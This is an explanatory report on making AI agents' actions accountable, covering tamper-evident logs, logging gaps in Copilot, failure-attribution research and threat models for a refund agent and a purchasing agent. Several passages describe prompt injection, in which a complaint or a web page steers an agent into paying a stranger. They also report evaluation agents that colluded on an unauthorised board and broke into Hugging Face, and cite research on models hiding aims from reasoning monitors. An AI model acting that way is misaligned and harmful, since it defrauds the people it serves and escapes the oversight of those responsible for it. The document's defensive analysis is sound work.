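A valid signature proves that a particular key was used to sign a text. The camera buyer's approval was genuine, and her screen showed the $80 figure, but she misunderstood what it was for. *Beyond the Mandate* recommends that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state plainly when any payee is allowed, and reject any maximum above the user's limit. To apply the last rule, the trusted surface must get her limit from a source other than the agent, perhaps a box where she types 50 herself.

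That works for a price, but Dana's request to refund the customer whose lamp arrived broken this morning can't go in a form field until someone turns it into an order number. If the agent does this and Dana signs, her signature shows that she accepted the agent's reading, perhaps without opening the complaint. She could read every complaint before signing, but then the agent would save her little work. If two customers had reported broken lamps that morning, her signature would be equally valid on either refund. To find out which customer she meant, an investigator would need her original request and both complaints, and even those might not be enough.

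## Making the log trustworthy

An investigator who compares Dana's request with the two complaints has to trust that the log contains the original texts. To protect them, OWASP recommends audit trails that nobody can alter, and Narajala and Narayan recommend signatures and write-once storage. Most such designs are tamper-evident, which means they can't stop an administrator with full access from changing an entry, but they let a reader detect the change.

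### A chain of fingerprints

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which the hash, or fingerprint, of each entry also covers the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the entry, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Real systems often use SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. A toy function can show the mechanism. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the refund amount, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 500.

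| Entry | Amount | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after someone changes 86 to 860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 540 | 540 |
| 2 | 86 | 826 | 600 |
| 3 | 120 | 726 | 720 |

If an administrator changes entry 2, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a fingerprint of 600 where the log has 826. The administrator can hide the change by overwriting 826 and then replacing entry 3's fingerprint, which depends on entry 2's. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who recorded the original fingerprint 726 beforehand can detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation service on a separate machine from the agent, acknowledges that its own chain has this weakness.

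Deleting entry 3 takes even less work. The log then ends at 826, and both remaining fingerprints are correct. The aiAuthZ chain also numbers its entries, which would expose a deletion from the middle of the log, but deleting the last entry leaves no gap in the numbering.

A chain can also raise false alarms. If one program writes 86.00 and another saves the same entry as 86, the fingerprints differ although nobody has tampered with it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this with a binary format with fixed rules for numbers and field order.

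### Signatures, trees and anchors

If the shop signs its log, an intruder who rewrites the chain also needs the private key. The shop's own administrator may have that key, though, and a signature can reveal only changes made after signing. Nian and colleagues point out that nobody can certify afterwards that an old log was intact when it was signed. If the shop signs its log on Friday, the bank can't rule out that somebody edited Tuesday's refund on Wednesday. If the shop signs each entry separately, the signatures don't reveal that the last entry is missing, because those on the other entries remain valid.

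A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the rest. The program computes a fingerprint for each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, the root. For four entries with fingerprints a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the shop gives the bank that entry, d, and H(a ‖ b). The bank computes c from the entry, then H(c ‖ d), then hashes H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d) together and compares the result with the root. It doesn't see any other customer's refund. These proofs stay small as the log grows. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured a proof of 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

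The tree is little help if the shop can replace the root along with the entries. Anchoring means keeping a copy of the root outside the shop's control, such as with an auditor, with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain. If the bank has a root that covers three refunds, the shop can't delete the third one unnoticed, because no log of two refunds produces the same root.

The Agent Flight Recorder collects events into batches, 100 at a time in most of its tests, and builds a tree for each batch. It then publishes

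Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the root of batch t. Each published value depends on the one before, so deleting a whole batch also leaves a visible break. No event content goes onto the blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 test transactions and projected that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, though such fees fluctuate. At the lower price, anchoring once an hour costs about $20 a year. A small shop should anchor at fixed times rather than after a fixed number of events. With 50 refunds a day and ten actions for each, Dana's shop would take almost five hours to fill a batch of 100, and until it publishes the root, somebody could still rewrite the batch. An operator who has noticed an expensive mistake might also delay the anchor on purpose, so an outsider has to check that anchors arrive on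 schedule.

The anchor can be on a blockchain or with a timestamping authority, which Bindschaedler and colleagues accept may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one in advance, as a shop and its bank could. Either way, the shop still has to keep the entries, because the bank can't reconstruct them from a fingerprint.

### Four ways a log can fail

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions to find out what each layer contributes. The table shows how often their checks detected the tampering.

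| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed tampering at one position in ten, the last entry, because no later fingerprint depends on it. The hash trees caught it because the checker still had the fingerprints from when each batch was sealed. An attacker who could replace those fingerprints too would escape detection, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies on another machine. Someone could also keep two versions of the log, for example showing one to the bank and another to the tax inspector. Each version is internally consistent, so only a published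 root can expose the second.

In all these tests, somebody changed a correct log. A log can also be wrong from the start, because the recorder wrote an entry incorrectly or didn't write it at all.

| Failure | Refund example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters an entry | 86 euros becomes 860 | The hash chain, or an outside anchor if the attacker recomputed the chain |
| Someone deletes the end of the log | The day's last refund disappears | An outside anchor that covers the refund |
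| An event never reaches the log | The supervisor's approval has no entry | A second record by another writer |
| The recorder signs a false entry | The agent pays a stranger's card and reports the customer's | A second record of the payment itself |

Cryptography is useful against missing and false entries only in that it protects the second record. It can't supply one.

### Copilot and the missing entries

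Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant, can read and summarise a company's files, and the company's audit log is supposed to show which ones it accessed. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a researcher at the security training company noticed in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the usual entry. He found the problem by chance while testing a feature that depended on the log, and was then able to reproduce it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used the flaw to read files unnoticed.

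Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025 and told the researcher that it did not plan to inform customers. He argues that any customer who used Copilot before that date may have an incomplete log. This account comes from the researcher who found the flaw, and his article is the only report that the AI Incident Database cites in its entry on the case, *Incident 1218*.

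If a customer had chained, signed and anchored every entry it received, all the checks would have passed, because nobody had altered anything. The researcher noticed the gap by comparing the log with what he had just asked Copilot to do.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a second case. For almost four weeks in August and September 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log certain administrative actions, including some related to agents' sharing and logging settings. An investigator who found an agent's log empty might therefore have been unable to learn who had turned off logging.

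### A separate recorder that relies on the agent's word

Zhang's *Right to History* argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything agents do on their own computers. Zhang built PunkGo to provide this record. Agents submit their actions to the program, which checks each one against the agent's permissions, adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. On one desktop computer this took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second. That is plenty for one person's agents, but a test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the program reloads all the earlier hashes each time it adds an entry.

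Zhang tested the log's completeness by submitting 20 actions. PunkGo logged all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones. It omits rejected actions by design, so an investigator could not tell from the log that an agent had repeatedly tried to exceed its permissions. However, when a rule holds an action for human approval, PunkGo records both the request and the decision, neither of which Dana's shop records.

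PunkGo is a separate program from the agent, which runs each command itself and then reports the result. PunkGo checks the report's format but not whether it is true, so an agent that paid a stranger's card could report that it paid the customer's and receive a valid receipt. Zhang acknowledges that the log contains what agents claim, and defends it as proof of who claimed what, when and under what authority. This is useful if an agent later changes its account, but not if the account was wrong from the start.

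PunkGo also has no defence against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the whole tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. The log can therefore protect her from her agents, but a bank in a dispute with her has little reason to trust it. Zhang recognises the need to publish the roots elsewhere, and PunkGo can already export them in signed form.

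### Where the recorder should stand

The most convenient place for a recorder is inside the agent's own program. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) proposes an audit trail that programmers attach to individual functions, so that it runs before and after each one and whenever an error occurs. Because it runs inside the program, it can link an action to the user's request and the model's reasoning. But a function that a programmer forgot to mark produces no entries, and an attacker who takes over the program also controls its recorder. Yu wants the trail to include the values passed to each tool, but the sample code records only the time, the session, the function's name and the phase, plus a description if there is an error, so the entry for a refund would again omit the card.

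The alternative is a gateway, a separate program that every tool call has to pass through. If only the gateway has the payment credential, the agent can't pay anyone without going through it. The gateway writes its log entry from the request it forwards and the response it receives, so the agent can't skip the entry or misreport which card received a refund. This works only if the agent has no other way to make payments. An old API key left in the agent's settings would let it issue refunds without a log entry.

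The Agent Flight Recorder also intercepts tool calls. Each event has eight parts:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that were checked, and the result
- the human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and tool outputs behind it
- the versions of the software
- the agent that delegated the task

These would fill most of the gaps in Dana's log, including the handover to the sub-agent, though none is specifically for her original request. The format leaves out the model's reasoning by design, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid logging it.

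Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one event in which a particular safety rule had been checked. A text search of an ordinary log returned that event among 79 matches, while a search of the structured log returned it alone. They wrote the queries themselves. They also compared their system only with plain text logs, so a mature commercial product might do better than the baseline. Per event, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for the plain log.

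Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not promise a complete log, because their recorder can't log an action that bypasses it. As future work, they suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. An operator could not then switch off the recording unnoticed, although a stolen hardware key would defeat the check.

Without such hardware, the best test for missing events is to compare records kept by different systems. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway's log confirms the delivery, but the authorisation server, which issues the firm's approvals, has no record of an approval for that email. If the server's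 log is complete, the claim is false, although the agent's log alone would have suggested that someone had approved the email. For another email, the server's log for that hour has been lost, so nobody can tell whether it was approved.

Zhao recommends comparing such records in both directions. A delivery that is missing from the agent's log is an omission, and an entry without a delivery may be an invention. *Hearsay* (2026) automates a similar comparison for harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools. A separate process keeps a second record of everything that passes between the harness and the model, and two checks search for omissions and fabrications. Each log format needs a rule of only 15 to 26 lines. Giving readers the second record without these checks did not improve their answers. The second record can prove that a model wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is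 true.

For Dana's shop, the gateway should keep the main log of every tool call, and someone outside the shop should receive that log's root hash every hour. The agent should also keep its own log, because the gateway records the refund but not the plan that led to it. If the two logs differ on what was paid, the investigator should rely on the gateway's.

However, the shop still runs the gateway. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the operator's domain doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. Keita and Homan face the same limit with research results. Their system registers every run, including failed ones, with an outside service, but it can't count runs that a researcher carries out elsewhere. The shop's refunds are easier to check because each one also leaves a record at the payment company that the shop can't edit. An auditor can compare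 those records with the gateway's log and ask about any refund that appears in only one.

### The cost of checking before acting

A gateway delays every action. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The ten actions in Dana's refund would take less than a tenth of a second longer in total, not counting the time the supervisor needs to decide. By comparison, a single response from a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

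Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a shop whose agents make 500 harmless calls a day would have to handle about six false alarms. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so Aegis may not block every attack by someone who studies the system.

The same program writes signed, hash-chained entries with the full values of each call, and it records blocked calls and approvals as separate events. In the refund example, it would record the blocked first attempt and the supervisor's approval. The entries identify the calling program and the session, but not the full chain of delegation, so an investigator would still need the tokens to trace the refund to Dana.

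To gauge how far existing software is from this standard, Nian and colleagues also used a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that had produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible but indirect, because the scan did not measure the logs, and how well a tool checks its input does not determine how good its log is. The raw count may also include many false positives. When they scanned another agent platform with a later version of the scanner, it automatically dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

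### When the log is gone

If nobody kept the log, an auditor may have only the text the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words as the model generates text. An auditor with the right keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, attribution at the level of whole agents fell to between 21% and 25%. Other methods reached at most about 4%, but even the higher figure is far too low to blame an agent for a failure.

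The shop would have to install the signal before anything went wrong. It might then learn which agent wrote the email to the customer, but the refund request is only a function name and a few values, probably too little text to carry a signal. The method can't reconstruct a missing approval or repair an altered entry, and Nian and colleagues did not test it against someone trying to erase the signal. They developed Aegis and the scanner as well as this method, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen all three results.

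## Finding the cause and the responsible party from the record

Suppose the shop has a complete and trustworthy log of the mix-up between orders 4417 and 4471. It shows the search agent's unranked list, the planning agent's choice of the first complaint, the supervisor's approval and the sub-agent's payment on the wrong order. Nobody disputes any entry, but the shop still has to work out which of these steps caused the wrong refund.

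### Which step counts as the cause

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem experimentally, using Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, a person or a model has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

They define a decisive error by imagining a corrected run. Let Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, adjust the later steps accordingly, and call the result τ′. The error is decisive if

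Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the mix-up, the shop would have refunded the right order if the search agent had ranked the complaints, if the planning agent had checked them, or if the supervisor had refused. The search came first, but the search agent's instructions did not ask for a ranking, so its unranked list may not count as a mistake. If it doesn't, the cause is the planning agent's choice. Two careful people could therefore apply the same definition to the same log and name different agents.

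*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead defines the origin of a failure as the earliest point at which the state of the run deviated in a way that led to it. By this definition, the unranked list could be the origin of the wrong refund even if the planning agent made the decisive error.

### What people and models find

Three experts on AI agents labelled the Who&When logs. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

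Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, in 53.5% of cases, but with that method it found the right step less often than random guessing would have. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, in 14.2% of cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent score is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in a run and a judge can name the right agent while pointing to the wrong action.

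Newer models do better on the same logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) tested five existing methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and they found the right step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When cases. The paper also built a harder test from 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, where the same methods scored between 2.8% and 13.2%. Its own method reached 24.1% for the step and 51.1% for the responsible role. Always naming the role most often at fault in each source of runs, without reading any log, would have scored 40.3% on roles.

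The highest published scores come from tests on errors that researchers planted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on labelled failures. The program compares the entries within a run and picks the one most likely to contain the error. The table compares its results with the others.

| Failures | Number | Best score for the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o | 184 | 14.2% |
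| Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 184 | 36.4% |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | 6,257 | 90.9% |
| Part of Who&When, RecordRoute | 126 | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant, RecordRoute | 218 | 27.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 24.1% |

A company may not get 90.9% on its own failures, because they will be natural ones and it may have few labelled examples. RecordRoute found 49.0% of the steps with planted errors when the agent software was absent from its training data, while always guessing the last step found 49.4%.

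The TraceElephant result matters most for logging. The best of these methods failed on almost three quarters of the dataset's traces. Missing entries can't explain those failures, because *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced the dataset, describes the traces as fully observable.

Finding the cause is difficult partly because people often disagree on the answer. When two annotators independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later reconciled the labels, so a model that scores zero on a run may have made a clear error, or may have given the same answer as one of the annotators originally did. Models also disagree with each other. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading models labelled 1,496 failures, and all three agreed on 766,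 about half.

The errors also tend to place the cause too late. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failures of coding agents, reports that 81% of its wrong answers fell after the true step, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. It often picked the point where a bad plan became visible in the code. At Dana's shop, a tool with this bias would tend to attribute the failure to the sub-agent that paid or the supervisor who approved, and miss the planning agent.

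These tools are still useful for narrowing a search. On the 126 natural failures, RecordRoute's first three choices included the right step 77.8% of the time, so a person could start with three steps instead of the whole run. The tools are also better at finding patterns across failures. In one system from Who&When, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about single cases. That would help the shop decide which agent to repair, but it would not settle a dispute about one refund.

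### What each step relied on

An ordinary log lists events in order. As Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connections. A provenance graph records them directly. Every document, instruction and action is a point in the graph, and arrows link it to whatever it drew on. For the wrong refund, the arrows would be these:

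| Item | What it drew on |
|---|---|
| Payment on order 4471 | The instruction to the sub-agent, the supervisor's approval |
| Supervisor's approval | The details on the approval screen |
| Instruction to the sub-agent | The plan |
| Plan | Dana's request, the list of two complaints |
| List of complaints | A search of the complaints database |

An investigator can follow the arrows back from the payment to the list and leave out any step that contributed nothing. She can also follow them forwards. If a message planted a false refund policy in the agent's memory two months ago, the arrows lead from that message to every refund that relied on that policy. In a log sorted by time, those refunds would be scattered among thousands of others.

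*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a graph of this kind that includes human decisions. When an agent proposes a high-impact action, a reviewer sees the action, the reason for it and its likely effects, then approves, changes or refuses it, and the graph records the decision. The paper also proposes logging the agent's goals, its plans and the intended result of each tool call. The shop could then check whether the supervisor's screen had shown the order number.

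Some evidence suggests that recorded handovers help. The method that scored highest on LongRCA Bench finds suspicious steps, looks up the instruction each agent had received, and checks whether the error was already in it. If so, the method treats the instruction as the cause, rather than the agent that carried it out. When Zhang and colleagues removed the handovers from a test on 200 runs, accuracy fell from 28.0% to 24.5%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The shop's original log omitted the handover, so this check would have been impossible.

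A provenance graph is weakest at the model. The recorder records the text the model received, but not which sentence affected the output. If the graph links everything in the input to the output, each step appears to rely on everything before it. Duan and colleagues made this assumption for the graph-based methods in their comparison, which reduced one of those methods to ranking steps in order of time. That method found 5.5% of the TraceElephant errors.

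An experiment can sometimes fill this gap. Suppose an investigator of the hijacked refund runs the agent 20 times with the original complaint and 20 times with the hidden line removed. If the agent pays the stranger's card in 18 of the first 20 runs and in none of the second 20, the line very probably caused the original payment, even though no rerun reproduces that payment exactly. The investigator can do this only if the shop kept the full input, the settings and the model version, and the vendor still offers that version.

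### How much weight written reasoning can bear

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not describe what drove the choice. For example, the planning agent could write "the first complaint is the most recent, so I will use order 4471", which would seem to explain the mix-up, and still have chosen the order for another reason.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model changed its answer to match a hint, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old by now, and agent work such as handling a refund differs from a quiz, so these rates do not carry over directly.

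Reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had much more trouble hiding their aims when a task was hard enough to require written steps. A complicated fraud might therefore leave traces in the reasoning. Picking one of two order numbers doesn't require written steps, so the planning agent's explanation could easily be an afterthought.

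More recent evidence suggests that errors are easier to trace when the reasoning has visible effects outside the text. TrajAudit (2026) was more reliable when faulty reasoning showed up in code or tool use than when the error stayed implicit in an early plan.

Silence deserves little weight. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the hidden line did or did not cause the payment. Suppose also that the model mentions such a line in 25% of cases where it acts on it, and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the line, the probability that the line was the cause becomes

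(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43.

The probability of an attack has dropped only from 50% to 43%, so the shop could not rule one out just because the model's reasoning didn't mention the complaint's request. A mention would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the model wrote "the complaint asks for a different card" before it paid that card. An auditor should still check that sentence against the complaint and the payment record. She should use the reasoning to decide what to investigate, but not base a finding on it alone.

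### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to attribute an attack to far more agents than any of these experiments contain. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried it out.

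METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own account on 26 August, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Those exchanges made it possible to count the participants and study how they worked together, but they also produced a very large record. At one minute per item, one person would need almost 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read it all.

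METR was more cautious about motive. It concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. This caution is appropriate because any conclusion about why agents acted has to rest largely on what they wrote to themselves and each other.

The definition of a decisive error is also hard to apply to this case. Correcting the action of any one of the 700 agents might have changed nothing, because the others would have carried on. The attack might therefore have had no decisive error under the Who&When test. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, recommends that future methods identify sets of responsible parties and their shares in a failure instead of a single point. That seems the only workable approach for an attack like this one.

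Hugging Face needed to know whose agents they were, and needed that answer sooner. Finding out took a week, while the account of how the agents had collaborated took more than five weeks longer. An outsider harmed by an agent may not care which of 700 agents acted first, as long as somebody can be held to account for all of them.

### From cause to responsibility

Even if the shop establishes that the planning agent made the decisive error, people and institutions still have to decide who must answer for it. The shop might bear the loss because it chose the agent, or the vendor might because it sold an agent that treats unranked lists as ranked. The supervisor could also have prevented the error, but blaming her would be harsh if the approval screen showed only the amount.

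A record that assigns cause or blame too early can make both harder to establish. Case (2026) argues in *Operational Identity* that records should let people refer to the same event while they still disagree about its cause and who is to blame. If the shop labels the entry "sub-agent error", everyone who uses the record has to adopt the shop's version. The dispute stays open if the entry describes the refund on order 4471 neutrally and lists the claims of the shop, the vendor and the bank under their own names.

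Case also describes a fault that an integrity check would miss. A system may apply an unwritten rule about which records belong together. Suppose the shop's policy treats a blocked refund and its retry as one refund, but the software gives every edited request a new case number. Each entry is accurate, but the refusal is filed under the first number and the payment under the second, so an auditor who searches under only one number misses the other entry.

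European law assigns some of the duties in advance. The EU AI Act separates providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

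Dana's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the shop used it to rank job applicants, the agent would become a high-risk system and the shop would take on a provider's duties. Six months of logs would cover the shop's 120-day dispute period. But for most systems the Act describes what the logs are for and doesn't list the fields they must contain, so an operator could keep every log for the required time and still have no record of who approved an action. The Act also leaves most questions of compensation to contract and liability law.

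In practice, several organisations hold parts of the evidence, and each can do something that the others can't:

- **The agent's developer** builds the logging. Besides inputs and tool calls, only the developer can make the agent record the plans it rejected and the way retrieved information influenced a decision. The developer should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- **The deployer** adapts the logging to its own business. The shop knows that it needs the card number and the approval. It also has to protect the log, watch for alerts and use the record when something goes wrong.
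- **The operator of the orchestration layer**, the software that starts agents and passes work between them, keeps the trail connected across agents and companies.

The last job is the easiest to neglect. If the shop rents its planning agent from one vendor and its refund agent from another, each vendor may keep a flawless log of its own agent, but somebody still has to give the two logs a common reference number. If the shop runs the orchestration itself, it is responsible for doing this, even if nobody there realises it.

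### What a threat model can settle beforehand

A threat model can settle the questions whose answers don't depend on how a particular failure unfolds.

| Before launch, a team can decide | After a failure, somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Who owns each agent, each handover and each log | Whether that owner should bear the loss |
| Which inputs, instructions and approvals the system must record | Which of them changed the outcome |
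| Whether "cause" means the origin or the earliest decisive error | Which step fits the definition |
| Whether the log includes written reasoning, and who may read it | Whether the reasoning reflects what drove the action |
| Who joins the records of different companies | How to divide blame when several contributed |

Naming an owner takes little effort and saves time, since a customer's bank then has someone to write to on the first day. It doesn't mean the owner is at fault. A contract between the shop and its vendors can also set out who pays for each kind of error, but applying it depends on how well the evidence shows which kind occurred.

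Agreeing on a definition of cause also helps, although it won't remove every disagreement. To find out how much remains, the shop could stage a wrong refund before launch and give the record to two people who didn't help stage it. If they name different steps as the cause, the team can ask them why. One may have assumed that the search agent was supposed to rank its results, and the other that it wasn't. The team can then write down whether ranking is required before any money is at stake.

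## One purchasing agent modelled with four methods

Dana's refund was small, but when a loss is larger, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. In this hypothetical example, an analyst models one system with four methods before it goes live.

Ines, an office manager at an engineering firm, asks a planning agent to buy 40 laptops from an approved supplier. The firm operates the agents and licenses the software from a vendor. The planning agent delegates the search to a sourcing agent and the payment to a payment agent, and these two share a service account, procure-svc. The payment agent can check payees against the firm's list of approved suppliers, but this check is off. Purchases below 50,000 euros need no human approval.

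The sourcing agent picks Halden, a supplier on the list, and looks up its prices on the web. One page claims that Halden now sells through a partner called Halden Direct, and gives bank details. The sourcing agent passes these details to the payment agent, which sends 48,000 euros to a company that has no connection to Halden.

Ines says she asked for an approved supplier. The firm says it left the settings as the vendor delivered them, and the vendor says the firm should have switched on the supplier check. All three could be telling the truth, given the log's single line for the payment: 14:06, procure-svc, payment, 48,000.00, success.

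### STRIDE per element

The analyst draws three outside parties (Ines, the websites and the bank), three agents as processes, and two data stores (the supplier list and the log). STRIDE's table gives her seven repudiation questions, which lead to these threats:

- Ines denies requesting a purchase, or says she requested a different one.
- The owner of a website denies having published an offer.
- The bank denies having received a payment order, or disputes the amount.
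- Someone denies having sent an instruction through one of the three agents.
- The log lacks the information to settle a claim, or someone has edited it.

The website threat matters because the owner of the page about Halden Direct can delete the text the next day. An analyst who takes the threat seriously would therefore have the system keep a copy of every page it relies on. Under spoofing, she would also notice that the sourcing agent can pass for the payment agent because they share an account.

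However, the diagram includes neither the firm nor the vendor, because the firm owns everything inside the boundary and the vendor exchanges no data with the running system. STRIDE therefore doesn't lead her to ask about two of the three parties that later deny responsibility.

### MAESTRO

With Huang's original lists, the analyst would find agents that deny their actions and people who interfere with monitoring. The later playbook's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* takes her further:

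- In the first phase, she asks whether any regulation requires individual accountability for financial transactions. The threat is that the firm can't name the person behind a payment.
- When she maps the architecture and its trust boundaries, she marks where the system loses the user's identity. Ines's name stops at the planning agent.
- Her checklist for the logs includes audit completeness, non-repudiation and manipulation.
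- Her checklist for security and compliance includes separation of duties. One account both chooses the supplier and pays it.
- When she reviews the code, she looks for places where the software drops the user's identity and substitutes a service account.

The last item describes the firm's problem almost exactly. But the playbook advises analysts to skip the code review if they can't access the source, for example when a vendor supplies the agent. With partial access, the analyst can still review the configuration, where she would find the shared account.

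The playbook also requires a named owner, preferably from the business side, for every risk that the organisation accepts or defers. If the team marks the logging threat as mitigated because a log exists, the playbook doesn't require an owner for it.

### OWASP's six questions

The purchasing system has no long-term memory and doesn't need people to function, so the analyst answers yes to four of OWASP's six questions. That leaves her with 13 of the 17 threats. T8, the entry on missing traces, produces most of what she finds about accountability:

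- Nobody can trace a payment to a person or a single agent.
- Nobody can reconstruct why the sourcing agent chose a particular payee.
- Nobody can verify that a payment complied with the supplier rule.
- An attacker removes a payment from the log.

Because of her "no" to the question about people, the analyst never reaches OWASP's closest match to the Halden case, an invoice fraud in which hidden text makes an assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. OWASP lists it under manipulation of humans because a person in that scenario trusts the assistant and makes the transfer, whereas in Ines's firm an agent makes the transfer.

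Her "yes" to the question about tools leads her to a useful control elsewhere in the guide, which requires explicit user approval when a tool performs a financial function. If Ines had to approve the payee, she might notice the unfamiliar name, and the firm would have a record of her answer.

### An attack tree

The analyst begins with a goal in Schneider's story format: "As the owner of a web page, I want the firm's agents to use my bank details so that I receive the firm's money."

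- **Goal: the firm pays the owner of the page** (AND)
  - The sourcing agent reads the page.
  - The sourcing agent passes on the bank details (OR)
    - The model follows the text as an instruction.
    - The model treats the text as a true statement.
  - The payment agent doesn't check the payee against the list.
  - No person has to approve the payment.

This tree is the best of the four analyses for preventing the theft. It shows that switching on the supplier check would stop the theft, but a filter for hidden instructions might not, because the page may contain only a false statement.

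This attack tree contains no threat to accountability, because the thief gets the money whether or not the log is any good. To find such threats, the analyst has to choose a different goal, such as a vendor wanting to prevent anyone from showing how its software was configured, so that the firm bears the loss. The branches would include a log without version numbers, an update that overwrites old settings, and traces that only the vendor holds. The STRIDE and OWASP analyses did not produce these threats, but attack trees give her no guidance to choose the vendor as the adversary.

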